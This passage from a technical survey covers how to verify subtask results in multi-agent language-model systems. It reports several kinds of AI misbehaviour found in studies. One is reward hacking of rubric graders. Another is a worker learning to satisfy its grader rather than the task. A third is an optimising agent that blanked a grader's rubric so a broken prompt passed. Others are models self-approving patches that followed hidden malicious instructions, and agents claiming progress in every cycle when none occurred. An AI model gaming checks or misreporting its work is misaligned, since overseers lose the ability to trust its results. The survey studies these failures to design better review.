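| Rubric scores, no rubric training | 72.26% | 51.10% |
| Rubric scores with rubric training | 74.84% | 60.26% |
| Full SERA, with the reward for splitting | 74.31% | 65.07% |

Untrained rubrics helped a little on one benchmark and not at all on the other, so a finer-grained score isn't enough by itself. Training the rubrics added 9.16 points on TextWorld-Sync. The reward for splitting added another 4.81 points there, mostly on the hardest tasks. It added nothing on TextCraft-Synth, where subtasks depend less on one another.

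Trained rubrics seem to help by giving the worker a more accurate reward. This simpler explanation fits the second row of the table better than Lyu and colleagues' conclusion that learning to judge subtasks improves the model's ability to solve them because the same weights do both. In that row, the model also learned to write rubrics, but its work still earned pass-or-fail rewards, and its success rate on TextWorld-Sync was 6.31 points below that of plain RAO.

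Further tests on TextCraft-Synth compared different rubrics. The success rate was 72.26% with an untrained rubric written for each subtask and 67.77% with a single global rubric for all subtasks. This drop is expected, because a criterion such as "no fully refunded order remains" is no use for judging a summary. When Kimi, a much larger external model, wrote and applied the rubrics, the success rate was 73.10%. The small model's own trained rubrics reached 74.84%, but the two results are too close to separate reliably with three runs.

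The researchers also added a reward for rubrics that spread the scores of different attempts widely. This reward needs no outside check, but success fell by 9.07 points, to 65.77%. Spread is a poor guide because it stays the same if the rubric ranks every failure above every success, and it can grow when a rubric separates attempts that all failed.

SERA needs the external judge only for rubric training. On TextWorld-Sync, it made 35,790 calls to the judge, about a quarter of the 147,800 made under RAO. Training took a little over 24 hours instead of 13 because of the repeated attempts at each subtask and the writing and scoring of rubrics.

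### Choosing between candidates from the bottom up

The trained rubrics can also guide a system while it runs. Lyu and colleagues had the model produce two candidate results at each selection point and keep the one with the higher rubric score. Selection starts at the bottom of the tree, so the system chooses the children's results before it compares candidates for the parent. In the sales report, the system would choose between two cleaned files before choosing between two versions of the whole data task.

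This raised SERA's success rate on TextWorld-Sync from 65.07% to 67.50%, and on the hardest tasks from 22.86% to 28.95%. The average gain is smaller than the standard deviation between runs without selection, which was 3.48 points. Letting the external Kimi model apply the rubrics gave almost the same average, 67.29%. For the model without SERA training, choosing by its own scores made no difference. It solved none of the harder tasks with or without selection, since selection can't help when both candidates fail. Unlike a review gate, this kind of selection can't reject both candidates.

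### When rubric scores drift from real success

Freezing a rubric stops an agent from adjusting it to fit the result, but the agent can still write lenient criteria in advance or score generously afterwards, and models may favour their own work. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that scores could diverge from real success.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured such drift in models that answer medical and science questions. One model graded the answers against rubrics during training, and a panel of three stronger models regraded them. With a weak training grader, the training scores rose sharply while the panel's scores levelled off. Among medical criteria that this grader newly credited, the share rejected by all three panel models rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

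Of the wrongly credited criteria, 36.0% had several parts, and the answer met only some of them. In another 34.6%, the grader gave credit for something the answer didn't state, and in the remaining 29.4% it accepted a loose match, such as a related concept or the same general topic. A parent can avoid some of these errors by giving each requirement its own criterion. For example, "no duplicates" and "no refunds" should be separate items, as they are in the list for the cleaning leaf.

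Better grading solved only part of the problem. After training with the strong grader on medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when judging by the rubrics. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also less accurate and much less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues found that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including content, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was for penalising errors or unwanted content. They caution that this correlation doesn't prove the imbalance caused the decline. Still, if the criteria for "write up the findings" only list the regions to mention, a long text with wrong figures would get full marks.

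Other researchers try to limit the problem by changing the rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in them before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model never trains on quite the same one twice. It also tests for drift by having a second, stronger judge grade the same answers throughout training. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is learning to score well with the training judge rather than to give better answers. A training judge that was always too generous by the same amount couldn't make the two sets of scores move in opposite directions.

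SERA's main protection against lenient rubrics is the outside check on subtask attempts, together with the program that checks the root task. That program also produced the reported success rates, so inflated rubric scores can't explain SERA's gains. The protection on subtasks is weaker on TextWorld-Sync, where another language model does the outside check. It also works only when attempts at the same subtask have different outcomes. If all eight attempts fail, SERA has no pairs to compare and skips the group, so a lenient rubric goes uncorrected on subtasks the model can't yet do.

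## What an accept verdict is worth, and what retries do to it

Suppose agents make 100 attempts at leaves of the sales report. With the example's values, 70 attempts are correct and 30 are wrong. The reviewer accepts 63 of the correct results (90%) and 6 of the wrong ones (20%). Of the 69 accepted results, 63 are correct, so acceptance raises the probability that a result is correct from 0.70 to 0.913.

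Bayes' rule gives the general formula, where p is the probability that an attempt is correct:

P(correct | accept) = pβ ÷ (pβ + (1 − p)α)

The formula is simpler in odds, meaning the probability that a result is correct divided by the probability that it is wrong:

odds after acceptance = p/(1 − p) × β/α

The factor β/α is the likelihood ratio. Here it is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, so acceptance turns odds of 7 to 3 into 10.5 to 1. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) calls this the verification odds law and uses it as the basis for a theory of how to combine unreliable problem-solvers. A rejection multiplies the odds by (1 − β)/(1 − α), here 1/8, so a rejected result still has a 0.23 probability of being correct.

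An accepted result is less likely to be correct when the task is harder. For a hard leaf with p = 0.2, acceptance raises the odds that the result is correct from 0.25 to 1.125, which is a probability of 0.53. So 47% of the accepted results are wrong, even though the reviewer is as good as before.

If the reviewer accepts all six leaves of the report and their errors are independent, all six are correct with probability 0.913⁶, or about 0.58. Without review, the probability would be 0.7⁶, or about 0.12. If the errors are not independent, Aksu's bounds put the probability with review between 0.48, if errors never occur together, and 0.91, if they always do.

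### Retrying until the reviewer accepts

The reviewer accepts all six first attempts with a probability of only 0.69⁶, or 0.11, so the system needs a way to continue after a rejection. The simplest is to attempt the same leaf again, up to T times, and escalate it if the reviewer rejects every attempt. Suppose each attempt is a fresh one, with the same p, α and β. It can end in three ways:

- The reviewer accepts a correct result, with probability pβ.
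- The reviewer accepts a wrong result, with probability (1 − p)α.
- The reviewer rejects the result, with probability 1 − q, where q = pβ + (1 − p)α.

The system reaches attempt t only after t − 1 rejections, so it accepts a correct result on that attempt with probability (1 − q)ᵗ⁻¹ × pβ. Adding this up over T attempts gives

P(accepted and correct) = (pβ/q) × (1 − (1 − q)ᵀ)

P(accepted and wrong) = ((1 − p)α/q) × (1 − (1 − q)ᵀ)

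P(escalated) = (1 − q)ᵀ

For the hard leaf, pβ = 0.18, (1 − p)α = 0.16 and q = 0.34. Some rows of the table don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Attempts allowed | Accepted and correct | Accepted but wrong | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 16% | 66% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 44% |
| 3 | 38% | 34% | 29% |
| 10 | 52% | 46% | 2% |

Extra attempts reduce escalations, but the accepted results stay in the ratio of 18 correct to 16 wrong, because earlier rejections don't improve the result that finally passes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the same formula and calls pβ/q the precision ceiling, because the share of tasks that end with a correct result approaches this value and can't exceed it.

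Retries are much more useful on the ordinary leaves. When each leaf gets three attempts, the reviewer accepts a result for all six leaves in 83% of reports, up from 11%. All six results are correct in 48% of reports, up from 6%. Among the reports in which every leaf passes, the share with six correct results is still 58%.

### Experiments with imperfect reviewers

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) demonstrated the ceiling on programming tasks. It used the tests supplied with HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, as the reviewer, then checked the accepted programs against a much larger set of tests. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. Even with unlimited retries, some weaker models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time.

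The researchers then gave each correct program 1 point, subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed, and gave 0 points if no program passed. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested, even though the score included no penalty for computation.

The limit in the experiment exists because tasks differ in difficulty. The models solved the easy ones within a few attempts, so late acceptances came mostly from hard tasks, where more of the accepted programs were wrong. The retry formulas alone don't explain the limit. For a single leaf with fixed rates, more attempts always help if an accepted result is worth having on average; otherwise, the best number of attempts is zero. For the hard leaf, the dividing line is a penalty of 18/16, or 1.125 points.

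The same thing would happen in a task tree whose leaves were half ordinary (p = 0.7) and half hard (p = 0.2). Of the results accepted on the first attempt, 79% would be correct, compared with 65% of those accepted on the third. A system that doesn't know which leaves are hard should therefore trust an acceptance less after several rejections. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes a similar effect in the selection of training data. It finds that the number of samples doesn't appear in the formula for the chance that an accepted solution is wrong, but that heavy sampling brings more accepted solutions to very hard problems into the data.

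A reviewer's α also depends on whose work it reviews. In Iyengar's measurements, HumanEval's original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is consistent with the results of Stroebl and colleagues, who compared the share of passing programs that were wrong. A strong model writes fewer wrong programs, so a smaller share of its passing programs are wrong, but its errors are harder to catch. A system that switches to a better worker therefore needs to measure α again.

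False acceptances hurt retries more than false rejections do. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, used a related model's past results to direct attempts towards mathematics, coding and proof problems that looked solvable. With an error-free reviewer and an average of 16 attempts per problem, this raised the share solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27%. On hard sets, where 1% to 9% of attempts were correct, the gain remained when the reviewer rejected 20% of correct answers but almost disappeared when it accepted 5% of wrong ones. A false rejection leads to another attempt, whereas a false acceptance ends the attempts with a wrong answer. If a model can never solve a problem, a reviewer that accepts 5% of wrong answers still has a 56% chance of accepting at least one in 16 attempts.

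Bae also shows which leaves benefit most from an extra attempt. The chance that the first correct attempt comes after exactly k failures is p(1 − p)ᵏ, which is highest at p = 1/(k + 1). A third attempt helps most on a leaf with p = 1/3, because an easy leaf has probably succeeded already and a nearly hopeless one will probably fail again.

### When feedback changes the next attempt

In practice, the worker often sees the reviewer's comments on a rejected result. The comments may help it do the task better, which raises p. They may also show it what the reviewer overlooks, which raises α. The table compares the two effects for the hard leaf with three attempts, assuming the change takes effect after the first rejection.

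| After the first rejection | Accepted and correct | Accepted but wrong | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 38% | 34% | 29% |
| p rises from 0.2 to 0.5 | 61% | 26% | 13% |
| α rises from 0.2 to 0.5 | 35% | 53% | 12% |

The reviewer eventually accepts 87% of leaves in the second row and 88% in the third, so a rising acceptance rate isn't enough to tell whether the work is getting better, and the results have to be checked separately.

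In *CAF-Gen* (2026), a system in which language models build structured representations of arguments, feedback from reviewing models raised the acceptance rate from 34.6% to 91.3%. The researchers compared a selection of final versions with the rejected first versions by hand and found the final version better in every pair. This suggests that p rose, although a result can be better than a rejected one and still be wrong.

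*STRIVE* (2026), a study of how models generate and judge text with graded plausibility, provides less clear evidence. For two commercial models, a GPT judge passed 28.3% of the outputs from a method without revision and 74.8% of those from a method with repeated revision. A Qwen judge passed 51.7% and 48.7%, respectively. Either judge could be wrong, but the gain measured with the GPT judge clearly depends on the choice of judge.

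Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes how a worker can learn to satisfy its reviewer. In PROCTOR, a system for improving prompts, one agent drafts a change and another grades it. The drafting agent stays in the same conversation during retries, so it accumulates the grader's objections. Wahi kept this arrangement on purpose, but warns that the loop can "converge on the grader rather than on the task". PROCTOR allows three attempts, and the grader can't approve a change that has failed a mechanical check. After applying a change, the system also runs the new prompt on its training cases and keeps the change only if the pass rate hasn't fallen.

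### Maestro Order, a harness built on the odds rule

Aksu (2026), in *Maestro Order*, turns the odds rule into a harness that can run any model. Its review gate works as follows:

1. The worker produces a result.
2. One or more reviewers check it.
3. If all of them accept, the harness returns the result and multiplies its odds of being correct by each reviewer's likelihood ratio.
4. If any of them rejects it, the worker tries again, with or without the reviewer's comments.
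5. After T rejected attempts, the harness abstains, which means that it gives no answer. It can also escalate the task to a stronger and more expensive group of agents.

Step 3 requires values for α and β. Maestro Order keeps running estimates and updates them whenever there is new evidence of whether a result was correct, for example from a later test or a person's spot check. If a reviewer's estimated ratio moves towards 1, the harness gives that reviewer's verdicts less weight. These estimates depend on which results get checked. If errors are discovered only when an accepted file causes a problem, the harness has no data on which rejected files were correct, so it can't estimate β. Planting known faults helps estimate α.

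The harness treats a reviewer's crash or timeout as a rejection. Suppose the sales report's reviewer times out on 10% of results, correct or not. Counting timeouts as rejections lowers β to 0.81 and α to 0.18, so the ratio β/α stays at 4.5 and the only drawback is more retries. Counting them as acceptances would instead raise β to 0.91 and α to 0.28, and the ratio would drop to 3.25.

An early prototype of Wahi's shows what can happen without this rule. An optimising agent replaced a code grader's entire rubric with a placeholder, and the grader stopped producing ratings. The surrounding program silently filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. Measured against the reference ratings, these defaults had an average error of 0.92, compared with 0.96 for the grader's real ratings, so the system adopted the broken prompt.

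A controller decides how much checking each task gets. It starts with one attempt, then estimates how much each available option would raise the log odds per model call. Options include adding a reviewer, asking for a revision, splitting the task, and taking a majority vote among several attempts. Logarithms turn the odds rule's multiplication into addition, so each independent reviewer with the same ratio adds the same amount. The controller takes the option with the largest gain per call, updates the odds, and repeats until the budget runs out or no option offers enough gain to justify its calls. If the odds are still too low, it abstains.

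Aksu reports these figures for a worker with p = 0.55 and reviewers with a likelihood ratio of 6:

| Reviewers who must all accept | Probability correct | Average calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.880 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 0.978 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 17.3 |

The first reviewer adds about 0.64 to the log-odds per call, compared with 0.05 for extra votes, so the controller would begin with a reviewer.

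These numbers come from a simulation that involved no language model. Aksu assumed values for p, α and β, and a program drew random outcomes from them. Because the simulation makes the same assumptions as the odds rule, its agreement with the rule shows only that the code works as intended. The assumption most likely to fail is that the second reviewer's errors are independent of the first's. Han (2026), also using assumed values, calculates in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* that shared errors lower the probability from 0.917 to 0.867 after two reviewers, and from 0.998 to 0.953 after five.

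### Where to set the acceptance threshold

How sure a system should be before it accepts a result depends on what a mistake costs. Let P be the probability that the result is correct, given all the verdicts so far. Accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − P) × (cost of a wrong acceptance). If escalating it has a fixed cost and settles the matter, the system should accept only when

P > 1 − (cost of escalating ÷ cost of a wrong acceptance)

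Aksu takes this from work on classifiers that may decline to answer, where it is known as Chow's rule. If a wrong acceptance is five times as bad as an escalation, the threshold is 0.8. An accepted ordinary leaf is above it at 0.913, but the hard leaf should go to a person even after the reviewer has accepted it, because its probability is only 0.53.

Many reviewers give a score, and the system accepts results above a cutoff. Raising the cutoff lowers both α and β. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that this trade-off, together with how well the worker's attempts cover the good answers, determines how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible one.

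The best cutoff also depends on whether another attempt is available. Iyengar tested cutoffs on agents fixing real software issues from SWE-Bench Verified. With a single attempt per issue, accepting only patches that scored at least 0.5 reduced the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. The system did best with no reviewer when it had one attempt, a lenient cutoff when it had two, and a stricter cutoff when it had four or more. Chow's rule explains the single-attempt result. The benchmark penalizes a missing answer as much as a wrong one, so the rule sets the cutoff at zero. A company that would rather have no patch than a faulty one should set a higher cutoff.

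A wrong result usually creates more work when many tasks depend on it, because those tasks may need redoing. Suppose an escalation takes 1 unit of work and redoing any leaf of the sales report takes 2.

| Wrongly accepted leaf | Leaves to redo | Cost | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-page summary | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Cleaned orders | 5 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Export from the database | 6 | 12 | 0.917 |

With a 0.913 probability of being correct after one acceptance, the cleaned orders just meet their threshold and the export just misses its threshold, so the export needs a second check or human review. Larger trees also need stricter review of every task. For the whole report to be correct with probability 0.95, Aksu's rule is to divide the permitted error of 0.05 by the number of tasks. That allows each of the six leaves an error of 0.8%, compared with 8.7% after one acceptance. Reaching 0.8% would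 take three independent reviewers with the example's α and β.

Maestro Order's design follows the same reasoning and puts more checking into tasks that feed many others. But *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) planted faults in more than 100 agent workflows and found little or no correlation between the number of tasks a step fed directly and the damage to the final answer. Faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by faults in the first. Among the steps between, those that combined many inputs were the most vulnerable. Ro and colleagues explain that later steps often correct an error made in the middle, but no later step can correct an error made in the last one.

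They measured the accuracy of the final answer, not how much work had to be redone, so the number of dependent tasks can still affect the budget. The loss from a wrong acceptance should also include the harm done if the error reaches the user. A threshold of 0.5 is probably much too low for the one-page summary, which a manager may act on without reading the rest.

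## Why agents review their own work badly

The reviewer in the sales report example accepts 20% of wrong results, whoever produced them. In practice, α is often higher when a model reviews its own work, whether in the same session or a new one. Suppose the agent that cleaned the orders left the refunds in and now reviews its own file. It could miss the error for four reasons, which need different remedies.

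| Why the agent misses the refunds | What helps |
|---|---|
| Its context still holds the reasoning that led it to think they were gone | A new session without that conversation |
| The conversation presents the file as its own output | A new session that presents the file as outside input |
| The file has the style that the model itself produces | A model from a different family |
| It doesn't know how the company records refunds | Outside evidence, or a model that has the knowledge |

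A new session does not change the model's style or knowledge. A different model can still go wrong if it reads the whole conversation, because it may accept the same mistaken reasoning.

### Reviewing in a new session

In fresh-context review, the reviewer gets the finished work in a new session, without the conversation that produced it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. The same model reviewed every piece under four conditions, in three runs. The scores are F1 percentages, which combine the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were planted.

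| Condition | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session, work only | 37.2 | 25.0 | 23.7 | 28.6 |
| Same session | 25.7 | 28.6 | excluded | 27.1 |
| New session, work and original request | 23.8 | 20.8 | 26.9 | 23.8 |
| Second review in the same session | 18.7 | 22.5 | 23.9 | 21.7 |

The first version of the paper reported a clear advantage for review in a new session over review in the same session, based on run 1. Song later found that 92% of the errors reported in the third same-session run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, and excluded that run. The remaining difference of 1.5 points is not significant (p = 0.26). Including the excluded run would make the difference significant (p = 0.043), so the original conclusion depended on data nobody can verify. A fresh review still does better than a second review in the same session (p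 = 0.004). The second review found fewer of the planted errors than a single review and raised slightly more false alarms.

The experiment is also a weak test of whether earlier reasoning hides errors. The model planted the errors in separate sessions, so they didn't come from the reasoning in the original conversation, whereas the cleaning agent's mistake would have. The same-session reviewer saw the original request, but the fresh reviewer did not. The matching program looked for Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 fresh reviews in run 1 were in English, so it may have undercounted the errors they found. In every condition, the average review missed more than 70% of the planted errors.

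A reviewer in a new session can still adopt the worker's conclusions if it receives them. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes an earlier pilot with a worker, a verifier and a director, in which the later agents could see the earlier ones' conclusions and merely confirmed them. The pilot was a side experiment in an unreviewed report, but many parent agents in task trees are in a similar position because they read a child's summary before they look at its result.

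### When the text counts as the model's own

A chat model's input labels each piece of text as either the user's or the model's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error in one place or the other and kept everything else the same. In the simplest example, the text claims that 1 + 1 is 3. When the claim was in the user's message, the model corrected it. When it was in the model's own answer, the model ended its turn without a correction. Tsui measures the difference as

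blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's turn)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when an error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that succeeds in 80% of cases when the error is the user's, but in only 28% when the error is its own, has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot across 14 models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. Lack of knowledge can't explain this gap, because the models could correct the same errors in a user's message.

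Training seems to be the main cause. The median example in ordinary instruction data contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however", while the medians for two datasets produced by reasoning models are 30 and 170. Training a small model on 5,306 examples from one of those two datasets reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, without any training, reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average.

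Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, have little or no blind spot on this test. Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of errors in its own turn with its reasoning mode off, 86.8% with "Wait" added, and 84.3% with the mode on.

Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the models saw these errors as outside input, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to see what was wrong with the rest. The 64.5% is therefore not an estimate of the share of a model's real mistakes that a new session would catch.

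In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied how ten models judge their own finished actions. In one test, models wrote patches for software issues and rated them from 0 to 10 for correctness. A randomly chosen working patch would get a higher rating than a failing one 99% of the time when the model rated patches in a new context. This fell to 92% when the model rated its patch later in the same conversation, and to 89% when it gave the rating in the same response as the patch. Ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, which would raise α more than β for a reviewer with a fixed cutoff.

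Some of the effects were large. In one setting, a patch followed malicious instructions hidden in the code, and a model was five times as likely to approve it when judging it as its own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 in a new context, but at 0 when the leak was its own earlier action.

Telling a model that it had written something had little effect by itself. The bias was also much weaker when the researchers replaced the model's own action with another model's. The model may recognise its own output, or the rest of the conversation may still favour the choice it made. The experiment doesn't fully separate these explanations, but a new session helps in either case.

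More reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias, which seems to contradict Tsui's result, but the two tests measure different things. Tsui's models could correct a planted error as they continued an answer, while those of Khullar and colleagues had to grade an action they had already chosen. A reasoning model may be good at correcting errors as it writes and still grade its own actions too leniently.

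Given these results, developers will probably underestimate α for a reviewer that will judge its own patches in the same conversation if they test it on a fixed collection of other models' patches.

### How much models prefer their own style

Early studies counted how often a model chose its own answer over another model's. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models could recognise their own text, and that stronger recognition went with a stronger preference for it. But a good model may choose its own answer because it is better.

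To allow for this, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared each judge's choices with those of three outside models. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to a Llama model's 52.3% of the time. The outside models preferred them 54.5% of the time, so if anything, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. The smallest Qwen model chose its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than the outside models did. Style explains part of such gaps. When the researchers had another model rewrite both sides' answers in the same style, the gap for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2.

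Even with this method, confusion can look like bias. A model that can't answer a question well may also be unable to tell which of two answers is better, and may pick its own by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took cases where the judge's own answer was the worse one and replaced it with an equally poor answer from a third model. If the judge chose that answer just as often, its original choice had nothing to do with authorship.

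Across 37,448 comparisons from four earlier studies, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. On the news summaries from Panickssery and colleagues' study, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summary about half the time, but it chose other models' inferior summaries even more often. But on a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own wrong answers 20 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers.

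Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared only answers of nearly equal quality, as scored by two outside models. They measured how often each of 20 models chose its own answer regardless of which answer was shown first, then subtracted how consistently it chose between other models' answers. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no bias. Bias scores ranged from 0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

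We therefore can't assume that a model will favour its own style, or that it won't. When Yang and colleagues had the most biased models compare relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity separately, the bias fell by an average of 31.5%. A simple warning may not reduce it. When Barzdukas and colleagues reminded an 8-billion-parameter Llama model of the bias, the reminder corrected none of its biased choices.

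In most of these experiments, a judge chooses between two answers by different models. In an accept-or-reject review, the reviewer sees only one result, so a preference for familiar style could affect the verdict only by making the reviewer more lenient or more severe. If a system picks between two candidates by the same model, the preference gives neither an advantage.

### What a different model adds

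Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, from mathematics to general knowledge. They compared models that reviewed their own answers, answers from the same family, and answers from other families. Their measure of usefulness is the verifier gain:

gain = P(correct | accept) − p

For an ordinary leaf of the sales report, acceptance raises the probability that the result is correct from 0.70 to 0.913, a gain of 0.213. If a self-reviewer accepted 95% of correct results but also 60% of wrong ones, its acceptance would raise that probability only to 0.787, a gain of 0.087.

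For strong reasoning models, the gain from review was largest when the reviewer came from another model family, smaller when it came from the same family, and smallest when the model reviewed its own work. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and others in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. Reviewers received the problem and the proposed answer, but not the conversation that produced it, so seeing that conversation wasn't what made self-review weak here.

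Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models already check their work as they solve a problem, so the errors that remain have survived one check by the same model. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers but in 1% to 2% of those by the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. This fits Li's finding, cited in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones do.

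Song's second study tested cross-model review on the 30 pieces with planted errors. It added 540 sessions with GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash as the reviewer to the 360 from the earlier experiment. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3% F1, not significantly above the 28.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 in a new session. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, scored 24.0%, so a different model isn't necessarily a better reviewer.

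Two reviews by different models found more errors than two reviews by the model that wrote the work. Every reviewer in the table worked in a new session and saw only the finished work.

| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The mixed pair's lead of 14.0 points over two Claude reviews is significant (p = 0.006). Its lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews is 4.1 points, which is not significant. In that comparison, which excludes one piece with a failed session, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors. The benefit may therefore come mostly from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, rather than from the models being different.

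The headline figures of 56.7% and 42.7% also come from favourable runs and are not typical. Claude's three fresh runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Depending on which runs Song combined, the mixed pair found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and two Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%. The mixed pair generally did better.

The two models seem to miss partly different errors. Of the 85 errors the mixed pair found, both models found only 35. Claude did better on its own code, with 40.7% F1 against 37.2% for GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 did better on the tutorials, with 42.1% against 24.5%. Song didn't test these differences for significance, and each category has only ten pieces.

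A different model also has its own gaps in knowledge. Song sorted the cross-model reviewers' false alarms by keyword and attributed 187 of 1,995 to the reviewer's beliefs rather than the work. In 136 of these, the reviewer flagged features or tools as nonexistent. In a task tree, such an objection could cause a false rejection, so switching models can lower β as well as α.

Song also tried withholding the original requirements from the cross-model reviewers. F1 rose by 3.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and fell by 0.2 for GPT-5.4. These differences were also not tested for statistical significance. A reviewer in a task tree needs the acceptance criteria in any case.

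### The agent's account and outside records

A reviewer may be unable to tell whether a result is good because nothing it reads contains the answer. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) examines this problem in agents that work for many cycles and decide after each one whether they have made progress. In the study, an agent repeatedly edited a website to increase sign-ups.

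A simulator calculated the signups from the page's size, the length of its text, the number of steps and whether it had a clear signup button. The agent couldn't reach the simulator or its records. The researchers kept the agent the same and changed what decided whether to keep each edit:

- the agent's own claim that the edit was an improvement
- a stronger model that read the files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts
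- the simulator's record of whether signups had risen

Each version ran three times, with six cycles per run. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but signups did not rise in 30 of them. The table totals each version's 18 cycles. Signups began at 33.3 on average.

| Basis for the verdict | Accepted real improvements | Accepted other edits | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's claim | 8 of 8 | 10 of 10 | 76.7 |
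| A stronger model's reading | 5 of 8 | 4 of 10 | 86.7 |
| The record of signups | 8 of 8 | 0 of 10 | 113.0 |

If the agent's claim is the verdict, α = β = 1. For the stronger model, β is about 0.63 and α is 0.40, for a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. Using the record as the verdict produces no errors here because the experiment defines an improvement by that same record.

One run shows how the agent's claims went wrong. The first three edits removed unnecessary steps and added a clear signup button, and signups rose from 33 to 104. The next three added an email field, a testimonial and other text meant to build trust. Each sounded sensible, and the loop recorded all six edits as improvements, but signups fell to 91 after the last three.

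The stronger model failed because it lacked evidence. It could calculate the size of the page from the files, but not how much a larger page would reduce signups. When the researchers replaced the goal with five requirements that could be checked in the files, such as an email field and exactly three steps, the same model accepted only edits that brought the page closer to meeting them. The agent's own claims were still useless, and half of the edits accepted on the basis of those claims made no progress.

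Park and Choi also tested whether the record helped because it gave the agent more detailed feedback. When the agent learned only whether each edit had passed, and not the number of signups, it still reached 110.0, close to the original 113.0.

This was a small pilot with one agent and one main task, and the researchers chose how strongly each feature affected signups. With different settings, the stronger model's ideas about good web design might have been right more often. The recorded signups are also a limited measure of whether an edit is good. In one cycle, the agent removed the step that verified email addresses, and the simulator counted more signups. The stronger model had rejected the edit because it would let in unverified users, and a company might well agree with that decision.

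The idea for the study came from a real service that ran a director agent and a worker agent for 61 cycles over about six weeks. The loop accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while signups, payments and visits stayed flat or at zero. After the operators added a check against real-world results, the next cycles shifted from writing analysis to releasing changes. This is a single case without a comparison group.

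For the sales report, the outside evidence would be the company's order database or list of refunds. Outside evidence can also help during training, as in SERA, where models learned to score their own subtasks usefully.

### The parent as a partial self-reviewer

A parent that reviews a child's result is usually less independent than it seems. Another agent did the work, but like OneManCompany's COO, the parent usually wrote the assignment, and often the acceptance criteria too. Both are in its context as its own output, along with the reasoning behind them.

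Suppose the user wants sales by the region where each customer lives, but the parent tells the child to total sales by the region of the warehouse. The child does this correctly, and the parent accepts the totals because they match its criteria. The report is wrong even though the child's leaf is correct. The parent can notice this only by questioning its own assignment, and models in the experiments of Tsui and of Khullar and colleagues often got that kind of judgment wrong.

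If parent and child run on the same model, they probably share gaps in knowledge too. The child is likely to read an ambiguous phrase in its assignment as the parent does, where a different model might have questioned it. The results of Lu and colleagues suggest that the parent will also accept more of the child's ordinary mistakes than a model from another family would. None of these experiments directly measured how often parents miss errors in their own assignments.

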